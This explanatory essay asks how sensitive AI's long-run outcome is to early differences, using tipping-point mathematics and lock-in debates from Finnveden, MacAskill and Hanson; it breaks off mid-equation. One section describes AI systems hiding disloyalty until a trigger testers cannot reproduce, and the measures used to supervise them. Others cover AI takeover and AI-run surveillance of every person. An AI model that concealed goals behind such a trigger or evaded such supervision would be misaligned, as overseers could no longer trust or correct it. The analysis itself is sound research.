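# How sensitive the long-run outcome of AI is to small early differences

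## Sensitivity, tipping points and structural stability explained

People who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence disagree about how much depends on small early differences, such as which company or country is ahead, what values developers give their AI systems, and which rules governments adopt and how soon. Some think a slight change in any of these now could decide what the world looks like centuries later, while others expect much the same world regardless. The dispute mostly concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Much of the literature also uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. AI could be transformative well before it is general in that sense.

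Anthropic and OpenAI are a useful example because their models score almost the same. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65 points on an index that combines nine tests, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, ahead of a Google model with 60 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fewer than five points therefore separated the top two. The two firms' previous models ranked in the opposite order on a different index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164.

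The gap between the United States and China is harder to judge. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quote Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who calls it "narrow and fragile". Two months later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls. If one side in either contest ends up permanently far ahead, the mathematics of change gives a precise way to ask whether a slightly better autumn for the other side would have reversed that outcome.

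### One equation with two endings

Write x for the balance between the two firms. Zero means that they are level, a positive value that the first firm leads, a negative value that the second does. Suppose that a lead feeds on itself, because it brings in customers, money and talent, and that this growth levels off once one firm has nearly everything. About the simplest rule with both properties is

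dx/dt = x − x³ + h

The left side is the speed at which x changes. On the right, x is the feedback, −x³ is the levelling off, and h is a constant advantage the first firm has regardless of who leads, such as cheaper electricity. Nobody has shown that competition in AI obeys this equation. It is useful because a reader can work out nearly everything about it by hand, and because scientists already use it as a toy model of abrupt change. *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025) uses the same cubic for each part of the climate system, and *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (2019) uses equations of the same family for ocean circulation, the thickness of the Greenland ice sheet and algae in shallow lakes.

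The value of x on the first day is the initial condition, the state the system starts in. The letter h is a parameter, a number in the rule by which the system changes. In the contest between the United States and China, the current gap between their models is part of the initial condition, while export controls that slow Chinese firms year after year are part of the rule.

When h = 0, the speed is zero at x = −1, 0 and +1. Between 0 and +1 the speed is positive, so x rises, and above +1 it is negative, so x falls. The state therefore settles at +1 from either side, and by symmetry the same happens at −1. These two points are attractors, states that a system settles into and returns to after small disturbances. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it, which is everything above zero for +1 and everything below zero for −1. Zero is the basin boundary,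 where a small push changes the final outcome. The system is bistable, meaning that it has two attractors under the same rule and the starting state determines which one it reaches.

Now compare a start at −0.01 with one at +0.01. The first ends at −1 and the second at +1. For the firm that would lose from the first of these starts, a push of just over 0.01 on day one reverses the outcome. The same push later does nothing, because the rival's lead has grown in the meantime. With h = 0 the equation has an exact solution, |x(t)| = 1/√(1 + (1/x₀² − 1)e^(−2t)), where x₀ is the starting value. For a start 0.01 away from level it gives these figures:

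| Time since the start | Size of the lead, which a push must exceed to reverse it |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.479 |
| 5 | 0.829 |
| 6 | 0.971 |

The lead passes 0.5 shortly after time 4, and once the state has settled, the push must exceed 1, a hundred times what was enough at the start. A small lead grows about 2.7-fold in one time unit. In AI, that unit might be months or decades, or small leads might not grow at all. Starting closer to the boundary lengthens the period when a small push is enough, but only slowly. If the lead starts at 0.001 instead of 0.01, it takes another 2.3 time units to reach 0.5.

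All of this holds only near the boundary. A firm that starts at 0.6 ends at +1, and a push of 0.02 in either direction only very slightly changes how soon it gets there. So even for this one equation, whether the outcome is sensitive to early actions depends on where the firm starts. A firm at −0.01 shows path dependence, meaning that its later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise, while a firm at 0.6 under the same rule does not.

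If we add random pushes to the equation, with a typical total of 0.05 over one time unit, a start at +0.01 leads to the upper attractor with a probability of about 61 percent, compared with 39 percent for a start at −0.01. With random pushes a fifth that size, the probabilities are 92 and 8 percent. With noise, then, a small early action shifts the odds by an amount that depends on its size relative to the noise.

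### Changing the rule instead of the start

If the first firm has a small standing advantage, h = 0.05, there are still two attractors, now at about −0.97 and +1.02, but the boundary between them moves from 0 to about −0.05. The same start at −0.01 is now above the boundary and ends near +1. Any h above roughly 0.01 would have been enough to move the boundary below this start.

As h rises further, the lower attractor and the boundary approach each other. They meet at x = −0.577 when h reaches 2/(3√3), about 0.385. Above that value neither exists, and every start, including one at −1, ends near +1.15. A bifurcation is a change like this in the number or kind of attractors as a parameter passes a critical value. The critical value is a tipping point, a threshold in a system's state or in a parameter beyond which the system moves to a different attractor.

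Lowering h a little after the system has tipped doesn't bring it back. At h = 0.3 the upper attractor still exists, and the state is already there. Even lowering h to 0 leaves the state at +1, although it started at −1, and only an h below −0.385 would send it down again. This is hysteresis, the failure of a system to return when someone reverses the change that tipped it. But when h is just past the threshold, at 0.40, a state that starts at −1 moves slowly past −0.577 and takes nearly twenty time units to reach +1. If h returns to 0.3 in the first half of that time, the system still ends up with the old outcome.

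A system can also tip without a parameter crossing a critical value. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes two other ways and demonstrates all three in a simple model of the Earth's energy balance. Noise can carry the state over the boundary between basins. Or a parameter can change so fast that the state falls behind the moving attractor and ends up in a different basin, even though a slower change of the same size would not have tipped it. A single system can have several critical rates of change, according to *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019). The cubic can't tip from the speed of change alone, because as long as h stays between −0.385 and 0.385, a state at the lower attractor can't get past −0.577 however abruptly h changes. This limits the example, since many worries about AI concern the speed of change rather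 than its size.

The strength of the feedback is also a parameter. If r is the coefficient of the first term, the rule becomes dx/dt = rx − x³ + h. With r = 0.1, the system is bistable only while h is within about 0.012 of zero. With r at zero or below, there is only one attractor, and every starting point leads to it. Models of economic growth with AI contain similar thresholds. The analyst may not know r, however. *Uniting Parametric Uncertainty and Tipping Diagrams* (2021) describes a model with a similar uncertain parameter, which has no tipping points when the parameter is below 3 and two when it is above 3. An analyst who places the parameter on the wrong side of 3 will either predict tipping points that don't exist or miss real ones.

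### Chaos

Talk of small causes with large effects often brings up the butterfly whose wingbeat leads to a distant storm. The butterfly belongs to chaos, which is a different property from bistability. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a drastically simplified model of a fluid layer heated from below:

X′ = −10X + 10Y, Y′ = −XZ + 28X − Y, Z′ = XY − (8/3)Z

Here X is the strength of the circulation, with its sign giving the direction, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and Z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Steady circulation is possible in either direction, but with these numbers it is unstable. In Lorenz's computer run the state spiralled outwards around one of the two steady points until about step 1,650. It then switched irregularly between circling one point and circling the other,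 sometimes after one turn and sometimes after three or more. Lorenz showed that in bounded systems that never settle into repetition, two states that differ imperceptibly may eventually become considerably different. This is called sensitive dependence on the starting state.

Lorenz also reduced the pattern to a simple rule for successive peaks of Z, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rule doubles a number below one half and otherwise doubles its distance from 1. Each step doubles a small error, so an error of one part in a million fills the whole range after about twenty steps. The numbers still stay within the range, and from almost any start, exactly half of them lie above one half in the long run. Such long-run averages are therefore predictable even though the individual values depend on the start. Lorenz drew the same contrast for turbulent fluids, whose statistics often behave regularly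 even when their details are unpredictable.

In the cubic, by contrast, most differences die out (starts at 0.3 and 0.6 both finish at +1), and a difference lasts only if the two starts are on opposite sides of the boundary. If the history of AI were chaotic in Lorenz's sense and had a single attractor, holding a meeting on Tuesday instead of Monday could change which companies exist in 2080 without changing the long-run share of good and bad decades. Nobody could use such a change to bring about a chosen result, either. Claims about lasting influence need something closer to the cubic, although a system can also have several attractors, some of them chaotic.

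### Structural stability and slightly wrong models

Bistability and chaos both concern what happens when the starting point changes under a fixed rule. Structural stability is the property that small changes to the rule leave the overall pattern of outcomes the same. Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin gave the first systematic treatment in 1937, for systems of two variables on a disk. A system dx/dt = P(x, y), dy/dt = Q(x, y) is structurally stable if, for any tolerance ε, there is a δ such that whenever the terms added to P and Q and their first derivatives stay below δ, a continuous and reversible distortion that moves every point by less than ε turns the old paths into the new ones.

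Structural stability is easy to check in one variable. Wherever the curve of speed against x meets zero, it must cross at an angle, not just touch. For the cubic with h = 0, the slopes at the three resting points are −2, +1 and −2, so a small change to the rule shifts the points slightly but removes none of them. At h = 0.385, the curve only touches zero at −0.577, and the slightest change either splits that point in two or removes it.

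In a structurally stable system, a small change to the equation preserves the overall pattern of outcomes, but it can still change where a particular start ends up. The cubic with h = 0 is structurally stable, but raising h to 0.05 sends the start at −0.01 to the opposite end.

Maurício Peixoto proved in 1962 that structural stability is the normal case for smooth flows on closed surfaces, since every such flow has structurally stable ones arbitrarily close to it. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that this does not hold for dynamical systems in general. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues recount this history in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) and conclude that anyone who makes predictions with a nonlinear model needs to give an argument that the model is structurally stable.

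Frigg and colleagues use the example of a fish pond. A forecaster expresses the fish population as a fraction r of the most the pond can hold, and predicts that next week's fraction will be 4r(1 − r). The true rule is slightly different, but over a single week their predictions never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting points consistent with one true state and ran them forward under both rules. The two sets of points overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but were almost completely separate after eight, so the forecaster considered what actually happened very unlikely. Over 2,048 random repetitions, the forecaster's eight-week probabilities were in line with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases.

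The four-week forecasts looked much better, so Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that sets its odds by them. Each simulated casino started with £1,000,000. Most went bankrupt within a few rounds, and all had by round 40, even though the gamblers knew no more than the house did. Giving the forecaster the exact starting state doesn't help, because the true rule and the forecaster's slightly wrong one soon produce different paths from the same start. A forecaster who has the right rule but knows the starting state only roughly can still give reliable probabilities, whereas one with a slightly wrong rule may be confidently mistaken and have no way to notice.

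The cubic gives the same result without chaos. Suppose an analyst leaves out the term h, whose true value is 0.05, and knows only that the start lies between −0.04 and −0.01. The analyst will assign a 100 percent probability to ending at −1, but every start in that range actually ends near +1.

Researchers dispute how far the argument reaches. Frigg and colleagues concede that they have plausibility arguments, but no proof, for the general claim about probabilities. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, with various co-authors, has rejected their case in at least four publications. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reply that the criticisms fail. Their claim is much narrower than a general warning against nonlinear models: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, then error in the model's form limits, in principle, how well it can supply probabilities fit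 for decisions.

In the fish pond, the two clouds look alike again by weeks 16 and 32, because both have spread out into nearly the same long-run distribution. Someone who cares only about long-run averages there can therefore accept the wrong rule. This doesn't hold for a bistable system, because a mistake about which basin the system ends up in never averages out. No one has a rule for the joint development of AI and society that is accurate to anything like 0.005 a step.

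### What a claim about a small early action has to establish

Someone who says that a small action now will matter for a very long time has four things to show.

1. There is a boundary nearby. More than one long-run outcome must be possible under the rule, and the world must stand close enough to the dividing line for an action of the proposed size to carry it across. Near-equality between rivals doesn't establish this. If leads fail to feed on themselves there is one attractor and no boundary, and if one side has a standing advantage of h = 0.3, the boundary lies at about −0.34, far from the point where the rivals are level.

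2. The difference persists. In the plain cubic it lasts forever because nothing else ever happens. With random pushes that typically total 0.5 over a time unit, the state crosses from one attractor to the other roughly every 30 time units, by a standard approximation, and the start is soon irrelevant. Halve the pushes and the wait rises to about 13,000. Persistence therefore depends very steeply on how large later shocks are, which is why so much of the debate turns on lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain probable than before.

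3. The direction is known. Being near a boundary raises the stakes of an action without telling anyone which action to take. The same measure can also move the state one way and the rule the other. Suppose that a restriction on a rival lifts x from −0.01 to +0.01, and that it also provokes the rival into building up an industry of its own, which brings h down to −0.05. The boundary is then at +0.05, and the restriction has not changed who wins.

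4. The conclusion survives small corrections to the model. This requirement pulls against the need for a nearby boundary. If the analyst knows h only to within 0.05 either way, the ending is unpredictable for every start between about −0.05 and +0.05, and those are the starts at which a push of 0.02 could do the most. An argument in terms of odds can still go through. If every value of h in that range is equally likely, a push of +0.02 inside the band raises the chance of ending near +1 by about 20 percentage points. But that figure depends on the cubic's being roughly the right shape, and on a feedback strong enough to produce two attractors in the first place.

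## The argument that advanced AI could make early differences permanent

An early difference can matter for a very long time only if it survives everything that happens afterwards, and very little in history has. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Rulers die, their heirs want other things, and new inventions change who is powerful. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove most of these causes of change, so that an institution could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Finnveden answered readers' objections to a summary posted on an online forum, and the full text (2023) is on the website of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

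They start from five pictures of the very long run:

- Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years.
- Life spreads through space and evolves rapidly towards maximal reproduction.
- Moral reflection reliably leads intelligent life to one particular goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- The future stays open forever, and nobody can ever predict what intelligent beings will choose over the next thousand years.
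- Society can stabilise many of its features for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, so the outcome depends on what happens early.

In each of the first three pictures there is in effect one attractor, so early differences don't change the ending. In the fourth, the future never settles. Early differences have a permanent effect only in the fifth, which Finnveden and colleagues defend as a possibility. They consider the fourth unlikely, but accept that someone could reasonably argue that any of the first three endings is probable.

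### Defining lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues proposed the definition of lock-in given earlier, which is in effect a sharp fall in uncertainty about the long run. They apply it to any important feature of the future whose outcome was notably uncertain beforehand. They measure the uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. Human extinction is one example. Another is a world in which independent groups send out colony ships in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible, even though almost everything else may keep changing.

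The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a different definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in means that key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that this requires deciding for whom the change is impossible. Suppose people build AI guardians that could amend a constitution but never want to. The outcome is then as settled as if the guardians couldn't change it. The uncertainty definition handles this case, but it doesn't distinguish a dictator's rash decision from the view of a society that has reflected for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind.

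### Storing values without errors

The first step of the argument is to record what the institution is for. Writing does this badly. For example, nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a moral problem created by a new technology, because they didn't write down enough. With AGI, a group could instead store a mind, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that has discussed many borderline cases with the founders. Later generations could start it up and ask it questions.

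The stored mind is data, which can decay. The standard remedy is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. If each copy flips with a small probability p between resets, three copies fail only when at least two flip in the same interval, which has a probability of about 3p². Five copies fail with a probability of about 10p³. Each additional pair of copies multiplies the failure rate by roughly p, so errors fall exponentially with the number of copies, while storage grows linearly.

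In the forum discussion a reader named Trammell asked what this would cost over a billion years. Finnveden answered with an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and a daily reset:

| Copies of each bit | After a billion years |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A given bit is still right with a probability of 0.4 percent |
| 3 | A petabyte of data probably contains a million or more errors |
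| 5 | The whole petabyte is intact with a probability of 99.99 percent |

Keeping copies at five separate sites would protect against earthquakes and accidental deletion, and would bring the total to 25 times the original storage. Trammell worried that a civilisation using 96 percent of its storage for redundancy might lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of decision-makers, would need this much protection. The scheme also depends on a working civilisation to supply electricity and replace old hardware.

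Computation needs protection too, because an error at one step carries over into the next. The simplest method is to run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of machines, so the number needed per step grows only as log w for a computation of w steps. Total work then grows as w log w instead of w. Going from a billion steps to a billion billion doubles the number of machines per step.

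This part of the argument looks sound if, as it assumes, errors occur independently in each copy. Voting cannot correct a mistake that every copy makes for the same reason.

### Keeping AI systems loyal

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a program that learns may still change its goals. If an AI system kept its goals in a separate file, the institution could mostly solve this problem by protecting the file. But people's values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which experience can change, and AGI's values might be similar.

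Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution could stay on course even if its individual AI systems sometimes drifted. For an important decision, it could run the original, unaltered system and give it only the information it needs. It could also run many copies, present the arguments to each in a different order and let them compare conclusions. Fresh copies could supervise systems that have been running for a long time, and the institution could often reset those systems to a previously tested state. Testing could miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it sees something the testers can't produce, such as the factors of a very large number. For such cases, Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision and tools for reading the system's internal computations. If drift were still a concern, the institution could forbid philosophy or stop technological progress altogether.

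Wei Dai raised the most damaging objection on the forum. In his example, a civilisation is committed to producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument for a more efficient way to do this. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AI systems share, so fresh copies would find it convincing too. If the chance of such a shared flaw is one in a thousand, no number of votes among the systems can bring the chance of error below that. Finnveden broadly agreed for civilisations that want to keep thinking about their values, though he guessed that open-minded ones with plenty of time would usually get things right. Civilisations that don't want to keep thinking about their values could be "unreasonably conservative" and let no AI system do anything resembling philosophy, which he called a bad idea. Dai also asked whether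 feasibility was the right thing to discuss, because a method of lock-in that wastes 99 percent of the universe's potential value is technically feasible too.

The economist Robin Hanson disputes the same step for a different reason. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) reviews *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues that immortal AI could fix a society's values. Hanson answers that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly, and software doesn't age but still rots. Another of Hanson's posts, *Will World Government Rot?*, explains how software rots. New features and changing surroundings tie together parts of a program that used to be separate, each further change becomes harder, and eventually someone discards the system and writes a new one. Legal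 systems also become more tangled with time, and older firms grow more slowly.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives a partial answer. The version of a program that people keep adapting rots, but a stored copy doesn't, and an institution can always go back to the copy. None of Hanson's examples is an institution that could restore its staff from a backup. But a system has to adapt to stay useful in a changing world. An institution that keeps resetting itself will fall behind unless the world also stands still or nobody can take advantage of its failure to adapt. So the claim that an institution can keep its values stable depends partly on it having no serious rivals.

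### Preventing disruption from outside

Finnveden and colleagues here assume a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power and any number of loyal AI systems. Because AI systems would do all the essential work, a strike or mutiny couldn't bring it down. Natural disasters are a small threat, since only a worldwide one could destroy every copy of everything. Asteroids and supervolcanoes usually do worldwide harm by blocking sunlight, which AI systems running on nuclear power don't need. The institution would still have to stop others from developing weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space.

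In the extreme case, an institution could assign one AI system to watch each person. Eight of the leading AI chips of 2022, which together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent, or about $88,000 per person per year. Finnveden and colleagues cite historical price falls of 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, and two more decades of that would cut the yearly cost to between $1 and $2,400 per person. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

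"AGI and Lock-in" presents the steps on storing information and preventing disruption as seemingly solid. It expresses less certainty that AI systems can be made loyal and kept that way. Although it finds no credible objection to total stability, it doesn't rule out every possible source of drift, and it concludes that an institution could probably eliminate internal drift for practical purposes. Its most confident claim is that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside alien civilisations, the paper also judges it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and says the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent. The case is therefore best supported for societies that give up growth and new ideas, which few people would choose.

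They expressly don't claim that the world could easily go in very different directions from where it stands today. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they couldn't later change, and perhaps most people would end up with similar values after enough thought. They also don't claim that stability would take a lot of deliberate effort. If people stopped dying, technology stopped changing and AI systems served every goal equally well, the world's values might settle by themselves.

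### MacAskill's mechanisms

MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) considers what is likely as well as what is feasible. He calls the uncertainty definition of lock-in the best he knows, but notes that it doesn't sharply separate lock-in from weaker kinds of path dependence. He looks instead for effects that could easily have turned out differently, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is.

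Some of MacAskill's mechanisms give people more control over the future. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the army and the police, and reload the original whenever the loyalty of its successors was in doubt. Immortality would let today's rulers stay in office. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime could also design its citizens to approve of it, and then it wouldn't need to watch them. Even a free society could fix its values if each generation designed the next to share its moral views, which would remove the fresh starts that moral progress may depend on.

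The last mechanism in this group is self-modification. A believer could choose to have unshakeable faith and the wish to keep it. But the same ability could also make values less stable, because people who can rewrite their preferences could change them faster than anyone has before, and groups that froze their beliefs might lose to groups that kept adapting. Which effect is stronger depends on what people choose and how much they compete, and the essay doesn't establish either.

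Other mechanisms reduce disruption. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything it can, inventions no longer upset the distribution of power. A single dominant government would have no foreign rivals. And if territory becomes much easier to defend than to attack, each power can keep what it has without dominating the others. MacAskill thinks this could be true of star systems, in which case their first owners could hold them indefinitely. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies outside it.

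In the space case, if nobody can take a star system from anyone else and nobody trades, every division of space stays as it is, so a group that starts with one percent more ends with one percent more. Unlike the cubic equation used earlier, this case has no boundary at which a small push has a large effect. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the possibility of such fixed divisions to argue that the value of the future could take many intermediate levels, depending on how much each group holds. On this argument, slightly better representation of good moral views when settlement begins could make the long-run future slightly better.

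A system that stays in whatever state it starts in is also structurally unstable. Suppose that two groups start with half of space each, and that purchases or gifts raise the ratio of one group's holdings to the other's by 0.001 percent a year. After a million years, one group holds about 22,000 times as much as the other. MacAskill allows for trade and expects the starting division to keep mattering greatly. For that to hold over millions of years, any steady advantage one group has in trade would have to be extremely small. He also notes that every past period in which defence had the advantage was temporary. Weapons eventually overcame both castles and trenches.

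### Lock-in escape velocity

None of these arrangements has to be permanent from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. In that time they make it very likely that they will last another 20, and during those 20 they do the same for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". So the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. He suggests that the founders of the United States may even turn out to have reached lock-in escape velocity by accident, if their country wins the race to superintelligence and then builds AGI-enforced institutions on the liberal ideas in its constitution.

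A regime that doubles its time in power at each stage is still likely to fail eventually if the risk per stage stays the same. With a 90 percent chance of surviving each stage, it needs 17 stages to last a million years and has about a 17 percent chance of doing so. To last a trillion years, it needs 37 stages and has a 2 percent chance. If the risk of failure instead starts at 10 percent and halves with every stage, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of never failing. To last indefinitely, a regime therefore needs each period in power to make the next one safer as well as longer. Better surveillance and more loyal AI systems might do this, but past regimes often weakened with age.

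*AGI and Lock-in* also gives a simpler argument. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of having entered one reaches 50 percent after about 690 years. It is only about 10 percent after one century, so an argument that lock-in is likely this century needs further support.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. If the future is equally likely to be good or bad, a fall of a third could mean a one-in-three chance that this century settles the outcome completely and a two-in-three chance that it changes nothing. It could also mean that this century is certain to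 shift the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21 in one direction or the other. The estimate doesn't distinguish between these cases, though the difference matters to anyone planning what to do now. MacAskill presents the estimate as his own view, and it rests on his judgement of how likely the mechanisms are.

Part of that judgement is that rulers will want lock-in once they can have it. His evidence is historical, and includes the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, which killed about 200,000 people and helped wipe out the Cathars, and the religious persecutions of Tudor England. These cases show that people in power often try to fix beliefs in place. They are weaker evidence that the results last, since Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass only a few years after Mary I made it compulsory.

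### Does one power have to take over?

Hanson thinks MacAskill's case depends on a takeover. He can easily imagine a world of many competing immortals, and points out that bacteria compete even though biologists thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal. He thinks the only scenario in MacAskill's book that comes close to producing a permanent ruler is one where a single AI system very quickly becomes more capable than the rest of the world combined, and he doubts this will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

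The 2025 essay describes several ways early differences could become permanent without a single ruler, which answers the objection that permanence requires a takeover. But each depends on another assumption. A country could lock in its own constitution and keep a stable share of world power, if it can still keep up with its rivals. Two countries could sign a treaty that the AI systems of both sides enforce, if each can inspect the other's systems closely enough to trust them. Or defence could be so easy that nobody conquers anybody, as long as defence keeps its advantage.

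MacAskill expects one country or alliance to come out far ahead, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn even a small lead into a decisive one. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also describes a possible outcome of AGI in which bottlenecks hold back progress and competitors soon catch up. The lock-in argument itself gives no reason to favor either view.

Hanson also worries about the safeguards against lock-in. *What We Owe the Future* proposes a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible, and limits on how far any one country can outgrow the others. The book acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", that society must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any body strong enough to enforce such limits could end up fixing values permanently, and probably much sooner than open competition would.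 In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he adds that today's forms of government would probably not hold a whole world together for long. A government run by futarchy, his own proposal for choosing policies through betting markets, might be competent enough to last, and then the future might depend greatly on the goals it was given. Hanson, the best-known critic of the lock-in argument, therefore accepts a version of its conclusion, but only if someone invents a much better way to govern.

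Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that only a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, could change. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill applies the idea of escape velocity to reflection, with short periods of reflection securing longer ones. Both proposals describe what a good central power would do, but they don't remove Hanson's worry, because whoever controls the tools that keep the vote open could also use them to close it. Finnveden and colleagues say that keeping it open and closing it might require some of the same procedures.

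### Many attractors and no known boundary

In terms of the cubic equation, AGI would strengthen the feedback, because a group in power could use loyal AI systems to stay there, and this could take the world from one attractor to several. AGI would also make the random pushes smaller. In the earlier example with random pushes, halving them a second time would raise the wait between switches from about 13,000 time units to about 350 trillion. Outcomes could therefore last an extremely long time even if AGI didn't end disruption, as long as no rare shock is far larger than usual. This is a good reason not to dismiss lock-in just because nothing has lasted until now.

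But there could be several attractors without the world being near a boundary between them. If Finnveden and colleagues are right that most people might reach similar values after enough thought, nearly every plausible starting point could lie in one basin. The outcome would then be permanent, but it would be the same whichever company had been ahead in 2026.

The argument also gives little guidance on which direction to push in. MacAskill's clearest case is dictatorship, which he expects to be bad because people who seize that much power are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and because nobody can make them listen to opposing arguments. He also thinks it would matter whether the United States or China came to dominate the world, but doesn't work out which would be better or by how much. *On the prospects of longtermism*, an article in *Bioethics*, agrees with him that values could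 lock in, but doubts that concern for the distant future would be among them as long as people favour themselves and those close to them.

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel to explain why past upheaval needn't continue. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in a slot. The comparison works for that purpose, but it doesn't help someone who wants to influence the result early. Nudging the ball while the wheel is spinning fast may well change where it lands, but nobody can predict the new slot.

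## The argument that early differences fade or cannot be steered

Suppose that in 2027 a country passes a law requiring its AI systems to refuse any order to help in a coup. A later government might repeal it. Or the country might have passed the same law in 2035 anyway, after a scare, so acting early would have made a difference for only eight years. Or the law might last a thousand years and change a great deal, but nobody in 2027 can tell whether the changes will be good on balance, since AI systems that won't join a coup may also refuse to help remove a tyrant.

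These are separate objections to the idea that early actions have lasting value, although people often group them together as "washing out", the fading of an action's expected effect over time. Making the law harder to repeal reduces the risk of repeal, but it doesn't change the chance that the law would have passed anyway. It also prolongs the harm if the law turns out to be harmful.

### Effects that disappear

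Philosophers first worried about unforeseeable consequences in connection with ordinary acts. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit who raids a village in southern Germany around 100 BC and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. An act that changes who is born affects more people in each later generation, so nobody can foresee most of its consequences.

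Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* replies that if many events are truly random, sparing Angie probably had little effect on the odds of a genocidal dictator in the 20th century. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change which card is likely to end up there. Random events in the two thousand years after the raid acted like that shuffle, so someone much like Hitler might have been about as likely to appear without Angie.

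Shiller illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98 percent of the time and one that lands tails 98 percent of the time. A player tosses one coin repeatedly and switches coins whenever the one in use lands the unusual way. The hundredth toss has just under a 51 percent chance of matching the first coin's bias, so it hardly matters which coin came first.

This is a bistable system with noise, much like the cubic equation with random pushes. If q is the chance of a switch on each toss, the remaining influence of the first coin after n tosses is (1 − 2q)ⁿ. After 100 tosses, 1.7 percent of the influence is left if q is 2 percent, and 99 percent is left if q is 0.005 percent. Shiller accepts that some special acts have lasting effects and argues only that routine ones don't. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that any small event in 2026 might decide the far future, but people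 who want to influence the first rules for AI say those rules are special.

### Tarsney's model

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), calculates how rare reversals have to be. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the far future. Many longtermist plans aim to put the world into some state S that will then last. According to Tarsney, the value of such a plan depends on four factors:

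- Importance: how much better S is than its absence.
- Tractability: how much the plan raises the chance of S.
- Persistence: how long S lasts once it exists.
- Persistence of the alternative: how long the world would otherwise have gone without S.

The coup law might not persist because it could be repealed, and the world without the law might not persist either, because the law might have been coming in 2035 anyway. The model treats both cases as "exogenous nullifying events", which are independent of the plan and after which it no longer matters whether the world started in S. Negative events end S, and positive events bring it about. The model adds the rates of the two kinds together, so a law that would stand for a million years makes only about fifty years' difference if someone else would have passed it after about fifty years on average.

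Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life, which serves as one unit of value. The alternative is research to reduce the risk of human extinction, where S means that the reachable universe contains an intelligent civilisation. If people eventually settle other stars, the expected value of the research is

EV = p × ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ · n((t − t₀)s)] · e^(−rt) dt

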